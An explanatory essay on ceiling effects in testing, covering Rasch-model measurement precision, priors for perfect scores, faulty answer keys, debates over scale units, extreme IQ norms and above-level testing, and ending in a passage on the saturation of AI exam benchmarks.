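# Test Ceilings and the Measurement of Ability Above the Human Range

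## Why a fixed test runs out at the top

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy for some of the people taking it. They answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores bunch near the maximum and no longer show which of them is stronger. Teachers see this when half a class gets full marks, psychologists see it when they test exceptional people, and AI developers see it when their models master a benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing systems). The usual remedy is to ask harder questions. This works only while someone can write those questions and knows the answers, which can't be assumed once the test-takers are better at the subject than the testers.

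If a group of professional mathematicians took a school arithmetic test of fifty sums, nearly all of them would score 49 or 50, and anyone who scored 49 would probably have miscopied a digit. Each sum is an *item*. The ability the tester wants to measure, here mathematical ability, is the *construct*, and the number of correct answers, from 0 to 50, is the *score scale*. The mathematicians differ widely in mathematical ability, but their scores are too close together to reflect this. The test has a *ceiling*, a level above which it cannot distinguish stronger test-takers from one another. Longer sums would spread the scores out again, but they might rank the mathematicians by patience with long multiplication instead of mathematical ability. How much evidence the answers hold about an ability is therefore a separate question from whether the score measures that ability at all. The first question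 can be answered with fairly simple mathematics, but psychologists have disagreed about the second for most of a century.

### From ability to answers

To work out how much evidence an item holds, a tester needs a model of how ability turns into right and wrong answers. *Item response theory* is a family of such models, and the simplest of them comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives every test-taker one number, the ability, and every item one number, the difficulty. The chance p of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

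p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The formula uses an exponential because, as Wright explains in *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model*, the difference between ability and difficulty can be any number, while a probability has to stay between zero and one. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success, p, is one half. In general, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal exp(ability − difficulty), so the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. Its unit is the *logit*. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by about 2.7. A test-taker whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and one whose ability is three logits above gets it right 95% of the time.

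Other models in the family add a slope for each item, since some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others, and a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses. Neither addition changes what happens at the top in a way that matters here.

When a test-taker answers r out of n items correctly, the *maximum-likelihood estimate* of their ability is the value that makes those answers most probable. Differentiating the logarithm of the answers' probability with respect to ability gives r − Σp, where Σp is the sum of the success chances over all the items, which is the expected score. This derivative is zero at the maximum, so the estimate is the ability at which the expected score equals the actual score.

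How firmly the answers fix that value depends on how sharply the curve bends at its peak. Differentiating again gives −Σp(1 − p). Statisticians call the sum without its minus sign the *test information*, and the *standard error*, the typical size of the error in the estimate, follows from it:

standard error = 1 / √(Σp(1 − p))

Each item contributes p(1 − p) to the test's information, where p is the test-taker's probability of answering correctly. Winsteps' *Information*, a page in the manual of a Rasch program, points out that this is the binomial variance of the item's outcome. It peaks at 0.25, when the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly, and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain, so a question that everyone is almost sure to get right provides almost no information about their ability.

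The sum Σp(1 − p) is also the variance of the raw score. In the Rasch model, the standard error of the ability estimate is therefore the reciprocal of the score's standard deviation, so the less a test-taker's score would vary on repeated testing, the less precisely it measures their ability.

### Fifty items of difficulty 0

Let all fifty items of a test have difficulty 0. The formulas then give the following.

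| Ability (logits) | Chance of success on an item | Expected score out of 50 | Chance of a perfect score | Standard error (logits) | Items needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | practically 0 | 0.28 | 16 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 47.6 | 9% | 0.67 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 49.7 | 71% | 1.7 | about 600 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 49.98 | 98% | 7.7 | about 11,900 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 49.998 | 99.8% | 21 | about 88,000 |

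A test-taker with an ability of 5 gets about one item in 150 wrong, while one with an ability of 8 gets about one in 3,000 wrong. For many purposes, this twentyfold difference in reliability is enormous. Yet their expected scores differ by only a third of an item, and both get a perfect score in seven out of ten cases.

The standard errors in the lower rows, such as 7.7 logits at ability 8, are better read as a sign that the test cannot measure ability at those levels than as an even spread of estimates around the true value. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and the test has only fifty items. At ability 8, the estimate is nearly always infinite (as explained below) and otherwise usually 3.9, the value for a score of 49.

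This problem is hard to see in percent correct, because scores vary less near the top of the test. The standard deviation of the score from one sitting to the next is 1.5 items at ability 3 but 0.13 items at ability 8. Error bars on the percentage are therefore narrowest where the estimate of ability is worst.

The last column shows why adding more items of the same difficulty helps little. When ability is far above the difficulty of the items, p(1 − p) is close to exp(−ability), so each further logit multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7, and doubling the length of the test raises its ceiling by only 0.7 logits. Holding the standard error at 0.5 takes 16 items at ability 0, about 600 at ability 5 and about 88,000 at ability 10.

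Sixteen items of difficulty 10 would measure as precisely as those 88,000. Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, noted that items of mixed difficulty discriminate less well near any single ability level than equally good items that all suit that level. A tester who does not know how strong the test-takers are has to spread the items out and accept this loss. Fifty-one items spaced a fifth of a logit apart, from difficulty 0 to difficulty 10, give respectable standard errors of 0.45 at ability 5 and 0.62 at ability 10. This raises the ceiling by 10 logits, the difficulty of the hardest items, but the standard error still reaches 2.0 at ability 13.

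A ceiling therefore has no exact location, because it depends on how much error the tester will accept. The fifty items of difficulty 0 measure to within half a logit up to an ability of 2.3, and to within one logit up to 3.9. A test that is useless for ranking mathematicians may still be good enough for checking whether a pupil can do arithmetic.

### What to do with a perfect score

The rule for finding the estimate has no finite solution for a perfect score. The expected score would have to equal 50, which requires a success chance of exactly 1 on every item, and no finite ability gives that. The likelihood keeps rising as ability increases, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The probability of fifty correct answers is 0.71 at ability 5, 0.98 at ability 8 and 0.998 at ability 10.

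Benjamin Wright of the University of Chicago, an energetic advocate of the Rasch model, saw this as common sense expressed in mathematics. In *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*, Wright (1986) observed that a perfect performance does not show how much more the person might know, and that the sensible response is to "give harder items". For testers who have no harder items but must still report a number, he proposed adding a prior assumption about the person's ability, in a form that makes its effect easy to see.

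The tester states a best guess M for the person's ability and an uncertainty S, both in logits. Wright turns these into an imaginary earlier test of N = 4/S² items, all of difficulty M, on which the person got exactly half right, and adds the imaginary answers to the real ones. If the tester picked the real test because it seemed suitable for the person, M is the average difficulty of its items. If that belief has the same weight as one answer, N is 1, and a perfect score on the fifty items becomes 50.5 correct answers out of 51. Since those items all have difficulty 0, the estimated ability is the logarithm of 50.5/0.5, or 4.6 logits, with a standard error of 1.4.

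If a tester's prior belief that the person is ordinary carries as much weight as two answers, the same perfect paper gives an ability estimate of 3.9, with a standard error of 1.0. If the belief carries as much weight as four answers, which corresponds to an uncertainty of one logit, the estimate falls to 3.3 and the standard error to 0.7. The stronger the prior belief, the lower the estimate and the smaller its standard error, even though the answers are the same.

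Practitioners place perfect scores by convention, and the conventions have changed. In 1986, Wright placed a perfect score about 0.8 logits above a score with one mistake, assuming prior belief worth one answer and items of the usual spread. In *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, Wright (1998) gave the rule of thumb that this gap should never be less than one logit, and that a gap above 1.2 logits needs a convincing justification. He also called the standard errors of such extreme measures indefinite.

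Priors are still useful because they give every test-taker a finite ability estimate, so averages can be calculated, and they make the estimates more stable. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items*, a 2025 paper on a richer model, reports the usual tradeoff, in which averaging over a prior lowers the mean squared error of the estimates but raises their bias. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a school class whose abilities lie near the difficulty of the test.

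Bayesian estimates of ability, which combine a test-taker's answers with a prior, are poor at the test's ceiling. Test-takers with abilities of 5, 8 and 20 logits who hand in perfect papers all receive the same estimate of 4.6. For the test-taker at 8, this is 3.4 logits too low, more than twice the stated standard error. The prior pulls the estimate down for anyone far above the items, and it can be trusted only where there is a population to base it on. There is such a population for twelve-year-olds, but for a new kind of machine, or the most gifted person in a generation, the prior is mostly a guess, and it determines the estimate at the ceiling.

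### When the answer key is wrong

So far every mistake has been the test-taker's. Real tests also contain wrong *answer keys*, stored answers that are themselves incorrect, and researchers have measured how common they are in some AI benchmarks. Against a wrong key, a correct answer loses the point. However able the test-taker, the chance of scoring on an item then levels off at some limit d below 1. If one key in fifty is wrong and nobody knows which, d is 0.98 and the success curve becomes

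P = d / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced a limit of this kind on the probability of a correct answer. The usual reason for including it has been human carelessness. *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities*, for example, uses it to allow for able people who slip on easy items. The same algebra applies when the error is in the answer key.

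For curves like this the information in an item takes a more general form, which Newsom (2025) sets out in a course handout: the square of the curve's slope, divided by P(1 − P). In the plain Rasch model the slope happens to equal p(1 − p), so the fraction collapses to p(1 − p) and nothing changes. With a limit below 1 it no longer collapses. For items of difficulty 0 and a test-taker far above them, the slope shrinks like exp(−ability), and its square therefore like exp(−2 × ability). With sound keys the denominator shrinks too, like exp(−ability), and cancels half of the loss. With faulty keys the denominator settles at d(1 − d) and cancels nothing. What remains is approximately

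information per item ≈ (d / (1 − d)) × exp(−2 × ability)

A strong test-taker makes few mistakes, so each one is informative about their ability if the answer key is correct. But if the key contains errors, the test-taker can also lose points for correct answers, which makes the few real mistakes hard to identify.

Setting d to 0.98 raises the standard error on the fifty items from 0.67 to 0.80 at ability 3, from 1.7 to 3.5 at ability 5, and from 7.7 to about 61 at ability 8. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the number of items needed by 7.4 instead of 2.7. Holding the error at 0.5 takes about 2,400 items at ability 5 and about 40 million at ability 10. Ability estimates also become infinite at a lower score, because 49 out of 50 already matches the limit of 98%.

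Barton and Lord found little use for their extra parameter. When they fitted it to four sets of student data, it improved the likelihood in only two and barely changed the students' ability estimates. These results fit the arithmetic, since a few faulty keys do modest harm at ability 3 and most students are below the level where the limit starts to matter. *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model* (Magis, 2013) later examined that function, which determines where on the scale the limit affects measurement.

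The formula describes only a single test-taker, marked against keys whose faults nobody has located. When many strong test-takers take the same items, the tester can detect a wrong key because they all lose the point on that item and often give the same "wrong" answer. The tester can then correct the key and recover the better curve. But someone has to judge whether the test-takers or the key is right, and people who can do this become scarcer as the items get harder.

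### Equal to what?

The answers to the items do not establish that equal distances on the logit scale represent equal differences in ability. The distance from 5 to 8 is 1.5 times the distance from 3 to 5, but the difference in ability may not be 1.5 times as large.

Replacing each ability and difficulty in logits with its exponential changes the Rasch formula to p = A / (A + D), where A is the new ability and D the new difficulty. Each person's chance of success on each item stays the same. But abilities of 3, 5 and 8 become roughly 20, 148 and 2,981, which makes the upper gap 22 times the lower one. Another scale gives each ability as the percentage of difficulty-0 items the person would get right. The same three abilities are then 95.3, 99.3 and 99.97, and the upper gap is about a sixth of the lower one. All three scales fit any set of answers equally well, and so does any other scale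 that keeps the test-takers in the same order, provided the formula for the success curves changes to match.

Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, used this freedom in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory* (Lord, 1975). In six sets of test data, the harder items tended to have steeper curves. He found this inconvenient, so he stretched the ability scale to remove the pattern. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) reproduces one of his transformations, a cubic polynomial that makes a small step near ability 3 almost three times as long as a step near 0 that was equal on the original scale. Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring the original scale to the new one.

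Stretching the scale does not move the ceiling. It rescales the standard errors along with the abilities, and the two test-takers at 5 and 8 logits still both get perfect scores seven times out of ten. But stretching does change claims about the rate of progress. If a student or an AI system goes from 3 to 5 logits in one year and from 5 to 8 in the next, progress is speeding up when measured in logits but slowing down when measured in percent correct.

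The standard terms for this come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. An *ordinal* scale conveys only rank, so any transformation that preserves order leaves its content intact. His classic example is the hardness scale for minerals. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, and only the unit and the zero point can be changed. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they tried to approximate interval scales. An IQ score starts out as a person's rank within a norm group, the sample whose results define what scores mean. Stevens wrote that, strictly, averages and standard deviations should not be used with ordinal scales, but he would not forbid them, because they so often lead to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio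 Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that modern users of Stevens's scheme ignore objections as old as the scheme itself.

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that nobody knows whether ability comes in equal units, and that the profession has avoided finding out. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he charged his colleagues with accepting the hypothesis that mental attributes are quantities without testing it, and then with ignoring the omission. An attribute can have an order without being a quantity, because levels of a quantity must also add up, so that one can be the sum of two others.

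Michell's sharpest argument, in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), is that the equal units of the Rasch scale seem to come from error in people's answers. If a tester could remove every distraction and lapse of attention, people would always solve the items within their ability and never the ones beyond it. The smooth Rasch curves would then turn into steps, and the answers would reveal only the order of persons and items. In most sciences, by contrast, cleaner observations improve measurement. Michell compares the problem to an astronomer who sees planets around a star only when there is haze in the way.

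Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied to the first version of the charge in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004). They conceded that nobody can directly test the assumption that an ability is a quantity. Psychometricians test it together with the model's other assumptions, such as the shape of the curves and the dependence of all items on a single ability, and they regularly reject models that fit badly. Most of science works this way, since no hypothesis can be tested in isolation. They also argued that real answers contain error, and that a theory without chance in it fits almost no actual test. Finally, they denied that measurement needs the additive structure Michell was looking for. An item might be harder than another for bright people and easier for the rest, because the bright ones suspect a trick, and the answers would still give the tester some information about intelligence.

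Michell has the stronger argument about the value of a good fit. Test makers commonly start with a large pool of items and discard those that fit badly, and he notes that with enough effort they can assemble items to fit any model. Ballou likewise complains that test makers select data to suit a model they have already chosen. But *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a discussion from the Rasch side, objects that any real data would fail the strict tests Michell would prefer if the sample were large enough, because no behaviour depends on exactly one trait and not at all on any other. Given enough data, those tests would reject quantities and mere rankings alike, so they could not distinguish between them.

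Defenders of Rasch measurement have a more constructive answer, called conjoint measurement. Suppose Anna does as well on a hard item as Ben does on an easy one, so that her lead over him exactly offsets the difference in difficulty. If Carla's lead over Dan offsets the same difference, the two leads are equal in this sense, without any need to assume a logistic curve. If such comparisons agree whichever pair of items the tester uses, the scale has equal intervals. Wright maintained in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* that it is almost impossible to think quantitatively without this linearity, and he saw no reason to settle for less useful numbers.

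The argument is sound within two limits. It restricts what Lord's stretching can show, because a stretched scale still fits the answers, but equal distances on it no longer correspond to equal swaps of items. The first limit is that the comparisons need items that both people sometimes fail. Above the ceiling there are no such items, so there is no evidence for equal units or for who is stronger. The second is that equality in terms of item swaps is only one kind of equality.

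Ballou illustrates the second limit with a hypothetical factory. Thirty workers rotate among thirty machines, and the owner knows only the daily output of each pairing. A measurement theorist finds that the data meet the conditions for conjoint measurement and gives every worker a productivity score on an interval scale. Then an engineer with a stopwatch discovers that output equals the share of time the worker is attending multiplied by the share of time the machine is running, and proposes the worker's share as the natural measure. The theorist's numbers are the logarithms of the engineer's. Each scale has equal units, but of a different quantity, and the owner has to decide which quantity matters.

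The same choice arises with school tests. On the logit scale, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability on a very hard item as on a very easy one, though most teachers would not describe their work that way. Ballou reprints results from a widely used American achievement test that its publisher scaled with item response theory in 1981. Average scores in mathematical computation rise by 186 points between first and second grade, by 14 between fifth and sixth, and not at all between eleventh and twelfth. Older pupils may stop improving at computation, which high schools hardly teach, or the scale may compress the upper grades because a step up there takes more learning than the same step lower down. The answer sheets are compatible with both explanations, so choosing between them would require evidence from outside the test, such as the hours of teaching each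 gain required.

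## Intelligence tests at the extreme top of the human range

Psychologists who build IQ tests avoid the question of whether IQ points are equal units by ranking people against others of the same age. Because the scale's meaning depends on comparison with other people, it has a ceiling that harder questions cannot raise.

### From rank to IQ

To make a modern IQ scale, a publisher gives the test to a norm group, usually a few thousand people who resemble the population. Suppose a nine-year-old takes the test and outscores 97.7% of the nine-year-olds in that group. On a normal curve, 97.7% of cases lie below the point two standard deviations above the mean. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the child's IQ is 100 + 2 × 15 = 130. Psychologists call this a *deviation IQ*. The conversion keeps only the order of the raw scores, so the IQs follow a normal curve even if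 the raw scores bunch together or trail off in a long tail.

The older *ratio IQ* was a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age, multiplied by 100. The German psychologist William Stern proposed the division, and Lewis Terman of Stanford University added the multiplication when he adopted the idea for his Stanford–Binet test of 1916. A six-year-old who did as well as the average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150, and one who did as well as the average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 200. Even scores this high were based on what the child had done on the test.

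Ratio IQs of 180 were common enough for the psychologist Leta Hollingworth to write a book of case studies, *Children Above 180 IQ*. On the deviation scale, only one person in 20 million would score that high, so the whole United States of her day would have had about two such children. An old score of 180 is therefore not comparable to a modern one. Ratio IQs also make no sense for adults, because test scores stop rising with age. A forty-year-old who performed like the average eighty-year-old would have a ratio IQ of 200 without being exceptionally able.

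### How rare can a person be?

The normal curve never quite reaches zero, so it gives a rarity for any IQ, however high.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Rarity | Expected number in a norm group of 2,200 | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.0 | 1 in 44 | 50 | 180 million |
| 145 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 3 | 11 million |
| 150 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,300 | 0.9 | 3.4 million |
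| 160 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.07 | 250,000 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 1 in 21 million | 0.0001 | 390 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8.3 billion | practically 0 | 1 |
| 210 | 7.3 | 1 in 9 trillion | practically 0 | 0.001 |

If a tester could rank everyone alive without error, the top person would have an IQ of about 195 and the second about 193. These scores would be the same whether the top person was slightly better or a hundred times better, because the scale reflects only rank.

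Actual norm groups stop providing data at much lower scores. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V), one of the most widely used IQ tests, has a norm group of 2,200 children. According to the table, about one child in a group that size would have an IQ of 150 or more, but a slightly unusual sample could easily contain none or three. Each child is also compared only with others of the same age. Spread evenly over ages 6 to 16, the norm group has 200 children per year of age, and the highest scorer among 200 would have an IQ of about 139. Publishers can reach somewhat further by smoothing the results across neighbouring ages, but beyond that they rely on the shape of the curve.

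### Extending the norms

Until 2019, WISC-V scores stopped at about 160. The test's subtests cover vocabulary, number sequences, visual puzzles and so on, and each has a scaled score with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The highest scaled score was 19, three standard deviations above average. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) raised the limit to 28 for subtests and 210 for the combined scores, or composites, in *Extended Norms*, at the request of an American association for gifted children. They used the original norm group and 108 highly gifted children whose results came from psychologists in the association.

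The test items could already separate some of the gifted children, but the old conversion tables gave them the same score. In *Similarities*, a subtest in which children explain what two things have in common, nine-year-olds with anywhere from 37 to 46 points all received a 19. Under the extended norms, they receive between 19 and 26. About 43% of the gifted children got a higher full-scale IQ with the new tables, though the group's average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3 and its highest score from 156 to 162.

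The rarities implied by the new scores are much less credible. Raiford and colleagues describe a nine-year-old, Child A, whose verbal comprehension score rose from 155 to 180. Child A scored the maximum 46 points in *Similarities*, which the new table converts to a scaled score of 26, or 5.3 standard deviations above average. Taken literally, that score means one child in 20 million does this well, and a score of 28 would mean one in a billion. A norm group of 2,200 and a gifted group of 108 are too small to establish such rarities, and a perfect score sets no upper limit on a child's ability.

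The published margins of error do not reflect this uncertainty. The extended tables give a 95% confidence interval of 152 to 163 for a full-scale IQ of 160, and 200 to 211 for an IQ of 210. The two intervals are equally wide, although the norm group would have to be several billion times larger to contain anyone at 210. They therefore describe how consistent scores are in general, and provide very little information about how well the test measures a child at 210.

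Extended norms also help less as children get older, because more of them earn every available point. For this reason, Raiford and colleagues recommend the tables mainly for younger children, and they note that most children do not need the tables.

### The Mega Test

Ronald Hoeflin, an American librarian and philosopher, tried to solve both problems with harder items and a larger pool of strong test-takers. His Mega Test appeared in April 1985 in *Omni*, a popular science magazine, and was meant to identify adults at the one-in-a-million level. It had 48 items, half verbal analogies and half spatial or numerical problems. Readers worked at home without a time limit, could use reference books and pocket calculators, and mailed their answers to Hoeflin.

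The items were hard enough. *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (Redvaldsen, 2020) counted 3,258 entries with an average of 15 correct answers. Only 21 readers got 40 or more, and nobody got more than 45. This leaves far more room at the top than ordinary IQ tests do.

Converting these scores into IQs was difficult. Hoeflin had no random sample of the population, and one would have been useless because almost everyone in it would have scored near zero. Instead, he asked entrants for their earlier results on standard tests and matched those to their Mega scores. The entrants had chosen to take part, nobody supervised them, and nobody checked the scores they reported. The psychologist Roger Carlson criticised the test on these grounds in a 1991 review. People who enjoy puzzles and have a month to work on them are a poor sample for inferring the distribution of intelligence,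 and those who remember a high IQ score are probably more willing to report it.

The reported scores correlated weakly with the Mega results, at 0.37 for the Stanford–Binet and 0.14 for the Wechsler test for adults. Of the 25 readers whose Wechsler scores Redvaldsen lists, the one with the highest IQ, 164, solved 15 Mega items, which was exactly average for *Omni* readers. The one who solved the most, 33, reported an IQ of 133. Some of this weakness is to be expected, because correlations shrink when everyone in a group is similar, and nearly all these readers had reported IQs of 125 or more. But with correlations this low, the Mega Test could largely be measuring persistence, skill with a thesaurus, or fondness for puzzles.

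Redvaldsen calculated new norms by assuming that the 1,566 readers with 15 or more correct answers were distributed like the top of the general population, from an IQ of 137 upwards. Hoeflin's scale has a standard deviation of 16, which puts one in a million at 176. By the new norms, the official IQs were too high by 5 points at 20 correct answers and by 11 points at 40. Redvaldsen still concluded that the test probably reaches the one-in-a-million level, at a score of 46, 47 or 48. This conclusion depends on the assumed distribution, because no reader had scored that high and, by his own table, the group should have contained only about 0.15 people with an IQ of 176 or more.

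Another attempt at norming appears in *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*, from the Mega Society, a club for people who score at the one-in-a-million level. The resulting IQs are within one or two points of Hoeflin's over most of the range and differ markedly only at the extremes, which include the high scores the test was designed to measure.

Hoeflin's next test, the Titan Test of 1990, was meant to be even harder. Only 391 *Omni* readers tried it, and Redvaldsen found that its ceiling was lower, at about one in 100,000. The test may have attracted a stronger group, in which a given rank reflected more ability than his estimate allowed for. Another possible reason is that some of the items were nearly the same problem. Five of them ask for the probability that ants walking along the edges of a solid avoid one another, each with a different solid, such as a tetrahedron or a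 cube, and working out the method for one helps with the rest. To convert Titan scores to IQs, Redvaldsen relied on eight people who had scored between 10 and 13 on the test and had also taken the Mega Test. The Mega scale was itself based on IQs that readers had reported from memory.

### Giving children a test for older people

A better way to raise the ceiling is *above-level testing*, in which children take a test designed for people several years older. Julian Stanley began doing this on a large scale in 1971 with the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. Children of about 12 and 13 who had scored in the top few percent on ordinary school tests took the SAT, the American college entrance exam usually taken at 17 or 18. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) report that the children's scores were spread out much like those of high school seniors. Children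 who had all scored near the maximum on the school tests differed by hundreds of points on the SAT.

The spread alone does not prove that the new differences matter, because they could reflect how well participants had slept or whether they had already been taught some algebra. The study's organisers could check this because they followed more than 6,000 participants into adulthood.

Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls, all in the top 1%, to about age 33. They tested whether SAT differences at 13 predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure at one of America's fifty highest-ranked universities. The top quarter achieved more than the bottom quarter. In deviation IQs, the bottom quarter covers roughly 135 to 136.5, and the top quarter starts at 142. The average gap between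 them is about 11 points, the width of the WISC-V confidence interval for a single child, so an ordinary test could barely detect a difference that still showed up in people's careers twenty years later.

Even members of the bottom quarter were five times as likely as the average American to hold a patent, according to *SAT test*, an encyclopedia-style article. This compares them with the general population, so it cannot show whether ability still matters within the top 1%.

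Kell (2013) tracked 320 people who, before turning 13, had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on the mathematical or verbal part of the SAT, a rank equivalent to an IQ of about 156. By age 38, 63% had an advanced degree, according to the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, and 44% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of Americans. Results were similar in a separate programme at Duke University, where 37% of 259 students at the same level earned doctorates, 7.5% became tenured professors and 9% held a patent by age 40 (Medical Xpress, 2016).

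Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, found that 4.1% of two broader groups from the top 1% had tenure at a major research university about four decades after the test. This is lower than the 7.5% in the Duke group, as would be expected if differences in ability still mattered within the top 1%. But the two figures count different kinds of posts at different ages, so the gap is only suggestive.

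The reason the high scorers did so well is harder to establish. The talent searches that found these children were meant to help them, with advanced courses and early entry to college, and the highest scorers may have received the most help. That extra teaching could have produced better careers even if the scores meant nothing. The effect is probably limited in the comparison within the top 1%, because every child in it had qualified for the search, but nobody assigned the opportunities at random. Parents with money and degrees can also help a child towards both a high SAT score at 12 and a doctorate at 28, so the comparison with ordinary Americans exaggerates what the score itself predicts.

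The outcomes are not fully independent of testing either. American graduate schools have long used exams that resemble the SAT, and a university career usually requires a doctorate, so people who are good at such exams have an advantage at each step. Patents are less affected by this problem. The two broader groups had also won $358 million in research grants, but this is a strange measure of accomplishment because it is what their research cost.

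Early scores may also show which children develop fastest rather than which become the most able adults. When Terman's colleagues retested 503 of the high-IQ children he began studying in the 1920s, their IQs had dropped by 9 points on average. Some decline is normal in any group chosen for extreme scores, because luck helped some members qualify. Terman's test also excluded two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won Nobel Prizes in physics. The follow-up studies support a claim about averages in large groups, and even in the highest-scoring groups, most people never patented anything.

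With these reservations, the studies are good evidence of real differences in ability above the ceiling of an ordinary test. They contradict the popular idea that intelligence stops mattering beyond some moderate threshold. But they extend only to about the top one in 10,000 people, and no comparable studies exist for adults with supposed IQs of 180.

Above-level testing works because older people have already written and taken the test. Adults wrote the SAT's items and knew the answers. Hundreds of thousands of 17-year-olds had taken it, which exposed bad items and showed what each score meant. A 12-year-old's 700 in mathematics is informative because colleges know what a 17-year-old with 700 can do. The ratio IQ had used the same method, comparing bright children's performance with that of older children.

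Hoeflin could not give his readers a test meant for a group more advanced than adults, because there was none, so he had to construct the norms from the readers themselves. Similarly, if a machine is more capable than every human, nobody above its level has written the items, checked the answers or established what a good score means. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* points out that people have so far judged AI by human measures such as the SAT and the bar exam, which stop working once the AI is more capable than people.

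### What would an IQ of 300 mean?

A ratio IQ of 300 is conceivable for a child. A six-year-old would have to perform like the average 18-year-old, which a tester could check with existing exams. The ratio definition does not work for adults. A deviation IQ of 300 is 13.3 standard deviations above the mean and would occur in about one person in 10^40. Only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so this rarity can only be calculated from the formula for the normal curve, not observed in people.

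In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and argued that people would have no idea from that number what it could do. The AI might have only a collection of special-purpose algorithms that solve standard IQ items extremely well and are useless for anything else. On the normal curve, an IQ of 6,455 would be so rare that only one person in a number with about 39,000 digits would have it. But Bostrom's objection would remain even if someone repaired the scale, because it concerns what the test measures. IQ items are useful because people who solve them tend to be good at other things too, and this need not hold for a machine.

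Despite Bostrom's example, not everyone agrees that IQs beyond the human range are meaningless. A population's standard deviation can also measure distances beyond that population's range. If a breeder produced a maize plant with more protein than any existing one, we could sensibly say that its protein content was 20 standard deviations above the average without working out how rare such a plant would be.

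This works for maize because protein has a unit, the gram, that doesn't depend on how other plants turned out. For intelligence, someone has to choose the unit first, and the choice greatly affects the result. If adult abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one logit, an AI 13.3 logits above the average has an IQ of 300. It would have an even chance on items that the average adult solves about once in 600,000 attempts, which is a clear and testable claim, provided that someone can supply such items and check the answers. But replacing every ability with its exponential fits the same answers equally well. People's IQs stay the same, because they depend only on rank, while the AI moves to about 286,000 standard deviations above the mean, which gives it an IQ of 4.3 million.

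Some parts of an IQ test have natural units. Testers can count the words a person knows, time reactions in milliseconds, or count how many digits someone can repeat backwards. If the average adult managed five digits, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a score equivalent to an IQ of 6,455 would take about 640 digits. A one-line computer program can reverse that many. Digits are a sound unit and the count is accurate, but the program has none of the reasoning ability that usually accompanies a long digit span in people.

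People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor, *g*. The writer Sarah Constantin has suggested that *g* may capture something abstract enough to remain meaningful somewhat beyond the human range. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relayed her argument on his blog during a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who defends *g* as a measure of people but doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea. Aaronson notes that *g* accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test, and that it correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness.

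These are facts about human brains, which are all built in much the same way. The correlations could hold in machines for a different reason, for instance if good general reasoning were the most efficient way to do well on many unrelated tasks. The digit-reversing program would then be an uninteresting exception, since it would fail every other subtest. To find out, testers would have to give many machines many kinds of tasks, including some unlike anything in an IQ test, and see whether the scores are correlated.

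## Exam-style benchmarks for AI models

AI developers already test their models on many kinds of tasks, mostly in the form of exams. An exam-style benchmark is a fixed list of questions with stored answers, and the score is the percentage a model answers correctly. Unlike an IQ, this score does not depend on how anyone else did. But it cannot go above 100%, and models have approached that limit on one exam after another. A benchmark is *saturated* when the top models score so close to its ceiling that nobody can reliably tell them apart by their scores.

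### From school sums to research mathematics

The table lists five well-known exams, from easiest to hardest. Saturation has no exact date, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Benchmark | Released | Items | Best score at release | Later score | Separated the best models for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | 8,500, about 1,300 of them for testing | 55% | 92% in 2023 | about 2 years |
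| MMLU | 2020 | 15,900 | 44% | over 90% by 2025 | about 4 years |
| GPQA | 2023 | 448 | 39% | 88% in 2025 | over 2 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2,500 | about 8% | 38% in January 2026 | at least 1 year |
| FrontierMath | 2024–25 | 350, now 338 | under 2% | 98% on the hardest tier in September 2026 | almost 2 years |

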